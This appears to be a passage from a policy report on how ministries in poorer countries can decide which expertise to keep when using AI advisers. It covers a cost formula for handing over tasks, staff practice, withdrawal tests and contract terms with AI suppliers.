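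Favaro (2011), in *Using Regional Institutions to Improve the Quality of Public Services*, identifies three ways hiring a regional body differs from importing goods. Governments can't shop for justice or security in a market, the supplier may not act in its clients' interests, and switching suppliers is much harder. AI advice makes choosing and switching easier, because a ministry can pick from several models and often change within weeks. But the risk that the supplier won't act in its clients' interests is greater, because client governments don't help run the AI company.

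Rare tasks are another reason to accept dependence. A country that licenses one mine every 20 years would spend $1 million between licences on two mining economists paid $25,000 a year each. With no mines to practise on, they would have 12 percent of their skill left by the next licence if they lost 10 percent of it each year. A consultant who values mines every month would probably do better work for less. Whaites also accepts that advisers may simply add to local capacity in small states, or meet short-term needs in organisations that already perform well.

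Finally, some ministries have no expertise to lose. If nobody at a ministry can forecast revenue now, losing an AI forecaster later would mostly return the ministry to where it started. It would be worse off only if it had relied on the AI in the meantime, for example by borrowing against the forecasts or no longer trying to hire an economist.

### Why not buy all of it?

Citizens need officials who can explain decisions and correct them. In Michigan, an automated system falsely accused nearly 40,000 people of unemployment benefit fraud, according to Régis, Martin-Bariteau and colleagues in *Governing with AI*. They also report that only 35 countries have rules that offer a remedy to people harmed by a government's AI system. Spanish police followed a computer's risk score for gender-based violence in 95 percent of cases, although they were supposed to treat it as one input among several.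 The score may often have been right, but an officer who can't say why can't properly explain the decision to the victim or the suspect.

A government negotiating with its creditors has to decide privately on the worst terms it would accept, and typing these into a model run by a foreign company would be risky. A locally run model would reduce that risk, but the government would still need someone who can judge whether the creditors are bluffing.

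A state that can't assess advice also can't bargain over it. IZA World of Labor's *Public sector outsourcing* notes that profit-making suppliers have little reason to improve quality that a contract can't specify. A ministry that can't tell a good revenue model from a poor one may therefore pay for a good one and get a poor one. GSDRC, a research service on governance, notes that more developed utility regulators seem to contract out more of their work. One likely reason is that buying expertise well takes expertise, though these regulators may also have larger budgets.

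### Would better AI make human experts unnecessary?

Human checking can make good AI advice worse. *Managing the Human Fallback* cites a review of experiments in which people working with AI often did worse than whichever of the two was better on its own, especially when that was the AI.

Suppose an AI system answers 95 out of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, an official answers 80 correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 23 questions, and the AI will be right on 19 of those. If the official overruled the AI whenever they disagreed, the ministry's score would fall from 95 to 80. Rechecking the questions they disagree on would be better. This would draw attention to four of the AI's five mistakes, but it would also raise 19 false alarms.

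As AI improves, then, officials who redo its work become less useful while it is available. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model what happens when it becomes unavailable. In their example, an organisation with an excellent automated checker catches 99.3 percent of errors, while one with a weaker checker catches 86.8 percent. But the first organisation sees little reason to have its staff practise checking. When the automated checkers first fail, its staff catch only 21.5 percent of errors, while the other organisation's staff catch 75 percent. The gap shrinks to 6 percentage points within ten periods as staff retrain.

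These figures come from a mathematical illustration. The organisation's choice may be sensible, since the better checker can lower its total costs even if the start of an outage goes badly. But a ministry may give the harm too little weight, because taxpayers or patients bear most of it. The argument is weaker for routine memos than for drug safety, because a ministry can usually get a memo from another model the same day.

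Someone must still decide what the government wants, and technical assumptions can include such choices. A $100 million benefit that arrives in 30 years is worth $41 million today at a discount rate of 3 percent a year, but only $6 million at 10 percent. The rate partly reflects a judgment about how much today's taxpayers should give up for later ones. AI can explain the options very well, but an official who has never heard of a discount rate may not notice that the result depends on which one the model used.

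Someone must also answer for the decision. Participants at Wilton Park wanted a clearly accountable human owner for every decision made with AI. If that person can't explain the AI's recommendation, naming them provides little accountability beyond giving the public someone to blame.

These arguments are consistent with a ministry employing far fewer specialists than it would need without AI. A few people who can recognise hidden choices, ask for alternatives and defend the result may be enough for many tasks.

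### Five questions for sorting tasks

To decide which expertise to keep, a ministry can ask how often a task recurs, how costly and reversible errors are, whether anyone can check the results, whether secrecy matters, and how quickly it could replace the supplier. Four of the answers fit into a rough estimate:

Expected yearly loss from handing over a task = *n* × *p* × (1 − *c*) × *L* + *q* × *D*

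Suppose a ministry relies on an AI supplier for a task that comes up *n* times a year, and each time the supplier has a chance *p* of making a serious error. The ministry catches a share *c* of these errors in time, and each one it misses costs *L*. The chance of losing the supplier in a given year is *q*, and managing until a replacement is ready costs *D*. The expected annual loss is then *np*(1 − *c*)*L* + *qD*. The ministry should pay for its own expertise if this would reduce that loss by more than the expertise costs per year.

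Suppose a mining proposal arrives once in 20 years (*n* = 0.05), the AI has a 10 percent chance of a serious error, and the error would cost $60 million. If the ministry catches 20 percent of such errors, the expected loss is $240,000 a year, not counting the risk of losing the supplier. An official who raised that to 60 percent would save $120,000 a year, far more than a $25,000 salary. Rare tasks may therefore justify someone who can check the work, even if they don't justify a team to do it. To stay in practice between proposals, that official needs related work, such as auditing existing companies.

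The value of secrecy is harder to estimate, because a leak might do no harm or might ruin a negotiation. If a leak would defeat the purpose of the work, the ministry should keep the sensitive part away from outside suppliers, whatever the other answers are.

This suggests a simple rule:

- Hand over a task if its errors are cheap or easy to catch and another supplier could take over in time.
- If errors are costly but the task is too rare or specialised for a full team, share or buy the work and keep someone who can check it.
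- Keep a task that recurs often enough for staff to stay in practice if its errors are costly.
- If a task is rare but also secret and hard to check, keep a small team and have it practise on old cases.

| | Translation | Tax forecasting | Debt negotiation | Drug regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often? | Daily | Yearly, with monthly updates | Every few years | Constantly |
| Cost of errors | Usually small, except in laws and treaties | High, but correctable during the year | Very high, and can last decades | Sometimes deaths |
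| Can anyone check? | Yes, a bilingual reader | Yes, against tax receipts | Hardly | Partly, against other regulators' findings |
| Does secrecy matter? | For some documents | Somewhat | Greatly | For company data |
| Time to replace supplier | Days | Weeks | Months | Months or years |
| What to keep | A reviewer for binding texts | A basic forecast by staff | Strategy and final judgement | Final decisions and local safety work |

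Governments can hand over most translation to AI. Canada used an AI platform to translate and summarise 11,000 public comments on its AI strategy, according to Régis and colleagues. Summaries need more care than translations because a reader can't see what they leave out. To check a summary, staff could read 200 randomly chosen comments and see whether it includes the points in them. A point made in 1 percent of all the comments would have an 87 percent chance of appearing in that sample.

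Tax forecasting is a good place to keep expertise because officials get feedback every month. They could make a simple forecast, get another from AI, and compare both with actual receipts. The AI forecast will often be more accurate, but staff will learn why, and they will still have a usable forecast if the AI becomes unavailable.

One percentage point of interest on $500 million of debt comes to $5 million a year, while a three-person negotiating team at $25,000 each would cost $75,000. Few poor countries negotiate often enough to keep such a team busy, so it could also manage existing loans and practice by replaying past negotiations. The government can hire lawyers and financial advisers who owe it confidentiality, and use a locally run AI model for the calculations.

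Medicines regulators already divide their work in much this way. Under what the World Health Organization (WHO) calls reliance, a regulator gives significant weight to a trusted authority's assessment but remains "independent, responsible and accountable" for its own decision, according to WHO's *Good reliance practices and examples* (2020). WHO's *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021) recommends that national staff concentrate on what others can't do for them, such as watching for side effects, checking products on the market and overseeing local factories. They can use a foreign regulator's assessment of a drug trial, but they have to look for fake tablets in local markets themselves.

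APACMed's *Reg Reliance Report 2026* (2026), from an association of medical device companies, records a concern, raised at a workshop, that this kind of reliance could erode reviewers' skills, though the concern was not based on measurement. The WHO's approach relies on public authorities with legal duties, so it doesn't show that a language model could replace them. A model could still help a small regulator read a long foreign assessment.

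### Working practices that preserve skill

Mixed teams and funded local posts have been tried with human advisers, but they are untested as ways to preserve skill in ministries that use AI. Experiments with AI give some support for having people draft before they consult it and record their reasons, but the participants were not officials. Regular practice and testing are well established in aviation and nuclear power.

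**Embedded mixed teams.** The Center for Global Development recommends that advisers work beside officials in government buildings, and that the government help choose them. Daily contact lets advisers see which official needs what training. This advice comes largely from its author's experience with African governments, not from a trial comparing mixed teams with other arrangements. Whaites adds that an adviser should work with a whole team instead of one counterpart, and should be judged successful only if the staff become more able to do the work. Judging that requires testing their skills at the start and again later. A ministry could set the same conditions for an adviser who brings in AI.

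**Having officials draft before they consult the AI** seems to help when there is enough time. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 Americans a task much like a policy official's. Acting as city council members, they had to decide whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water pollution it had caused in exchange for the city dropping its lawsuits. They had seven documents of varying reliability and wrote an essay giving their reasons. Some had a chatbot based on GPT-4o throughout, some had it only for the first or last third of the time, and some didn't have it at all.

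With 30 minutes, people who started without the chatbot scored about 5.8 points, whether or not they got it later, while those who had it throughout scored 4.7. With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot throughout did best, scoring 3.5, compared with 2.8 for those who never had it and 1.9 for those who got it near the end. The overall reversal between the two time limits was statistically clear, but the differences between individual groups with 30 minutes could have been due to chance.

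People who got the chatbot late wrote more balanced essays than those who never had it. Those who had it throughout remembered less of the documents than those without it. The groups rated their own thinking almost the same, so a ministry shouldn't rely on staff to notice how AI affects their work. A sensible rule would be to draft without AI first when there is time, and to use it from the start in an emergency.

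*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes keeping experts mentally engaged by having them write a detailed rationale for their judgements or list ways the decision could fail. Related experiments suggest that the form of the exercise matters. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people missed the fewest AI errors when prompts made them examine the AI's assumptions, and the most when prompts posed "what if" questions.

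Extra paperwork can make officials less likely to challenge an AI's advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took more effort. If officials have to write a page to reject the AI's advice but only tick a box to accept it, many will accept it. A better form would ask for the same two or three sentences either way, including the assumption that matters most.

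The contrast between Botswana and Afghanistan suggests that a government needs money for salaries to keep the people it trains. Wilton Park's participants also recommended funding institutions and people as well as projects. Replacements take time to train, so a ministry also needs spare staff. Gan and Gan calculate that if an organisation loses 10 percent of its capability each year and new training takes four years to take effect, it must start with 37 percent more capability than it needs. A ministry that must always have ten competent tax analysts would need about 14 now. Few poor ministries could afford this, but they could reduce the number by shortening the training or sharing specialists with a university.

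Regular practice and tests can help preserve expertise. American nuclear reactor operators must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every three months to keep their active status. Those who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning, and all operators take a yearly test. Airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 pilots in which recent practice predicted manual flying skill better than total experience did. That finding supports regular practice, though flying a plane differs greatly from forecasting revenue.

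There is no good evidence yet on how much practice officials need. In a simulation in *The enrichment paradox* (2026), simulated people who went without AI one day in five ended up with 92 percent more capability than the baseline, but the result depends on the simulation's assumptions. A ministry would do better to test its own staff and adjust the amount of practice accordingly.

### How to run a withdrawal test

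In the closest existing example, a small study titled *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten frequent users in South Korea, six of them students, to go without language models for four working days. The participants postponed or dropped some tasks, accepted lower standards in others and underestimated how long work would take. Some realised they had been handing over core tasks of their profession, and one described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug". But the participants also felt they understood their work better, and some found colleagues more helpful than the AI.

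A tax policy unit with 12 officials could run a more rigorous test as follows:

1. **Set the standard.** Managers choose one function and decide what would be acceptable without AI, such as a VAT forecast within three days that an official can explain to the minister.
2. **Prepare old cases.** An outside expert collects 20 old files and puts one serious error into each of ten. The sound files are necessary because an official who rejected everything would catch every error.
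3. **Compare work with and without AI.** Each official checks ten files with AI and ten without, half of them flawed in each group. The organisers vary which files each person checks with AI. In one or two cases, they also replace the AI's comments with wrong ones to see if anyone notices.
4. **Remove AI for a week.** The unit does its normal work with AI blocked for everyone, except in emergencies. Officials note when they would have used it, what they did instead and what they put off.
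5. **Grade the results.** Experts from a university or another ministry mark the work without knowing whether the official had AI.
6. **Act and repeat.** Managers arrange training, fill a post or line up another supplier, then test again in six months. One later test should use the stored fallback model in place of the usual one.

Blocking access to AI works better than asking people not to use it, since some programmers used it even when told not to. *Beyond Code* (2025) argues that a sudden loss of access for all users also gives researchers cleaner evidence than gradual adoption, because users don't choose whether or when they lose access.

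The 12 officials would check 60 flawed files without AI. If they caught half the errors, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points, and probably more because officials differ in ability. The test could therefore reveal a serious weakness but not a small decline. It would show only whether staff can do the work now, so the ministry also needs results from before it adopted AI to tell whether skill has fallen.

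A ministry that works slowly for a week without AI does not necessarily depend on it. Oh and colleagues interpret many of the problems they saw as signs that people had organised their work around AI rather than lost skill. If the ministry produces a sound forecast two days late, it may need only a better emergency plan. It is dependent if nobody can produce the forecast before the budget is due and no replacement is available.

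The test can also help managers plan for an outage. In Gan and Gan's example, staff without their usual checker caught 21.5 percent of errors when they accepted false alarms on 5 percent of sound cases, and 50.6 percent when they accepted false alarms on 20 percent. A ministry could tell officials to send more doubtful cases for a second look until the AI is working again.

Untested plans can fail badly. Régis and colleagues describe a 2025 fire at a South Korean government data centre that disabled 647 systems and cut off essential services for weeks. Staff should have the withdrawal test's results before an emergency. Managers should not use the results to punish individuals, because that would give staff a strong reason to hide how much they rely on AI.

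### What to put in the contract

The Eastern Caribbean Central Bank already makes banks plan for the loss of important suppliers. According to a summary of its *Prudential Standard for the Outsourcing of Services* (2022), banks must investigate suppliers, keep contingency plans, give supervisors continuous access and get approval for significant contracts. A finance ministry could reasonably set similar terms for its own AI supplier, though evidence from banking doesn't show how well they would work for AI.

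The standard terms Sofi wants should include enough notice for a ministry to switch models before the company retires the old one. Testing a replacement on five services could take one official ten weeks, so six months' notice would also leave time to find a supplier and fix problems. The contract should also require the company to keep the old version available during that period, since notice is much less useful if the ministry can't compare the old model with its replacement.

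A price clause should cover what happens when free credits run out. It could fix a maximum price for two years and let the ministry benefit if the public price falls. It should also limit total monthly spending, not just the price per token.

The ministry should be able to export its files, conversation records, prompts and any adapted model in a form that another supplier can use. It should also keep its test questions and correct answers, because prompts written for one model may work less well with another, and the ministry can use them to find which prompts need changing. After the export, the company should delete its copies, except where the law requires it to keep them.

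Public disclosure lets people outside the agreement find problems that neither side wants to mention. The government could publish the contract, the price and a list of the system's uses, leaving out taxpayers' data and security details. Régis and colleagues recommend public registers of government AI systems that include their known limitations, and cite Canada as an example.

A small ministry may be unable to get these terms alone. Régis and colleagues suggest that governments buy together, as they have with vaccines, to win audit rights and guarantees that they can move their data. But a contract can't stop a foreign government from ordering a company to cut off access, as the United States did in June 2026. The contract can still require the company to tell customers immediately, refund unused payments and help them move their work, if the order allows it.
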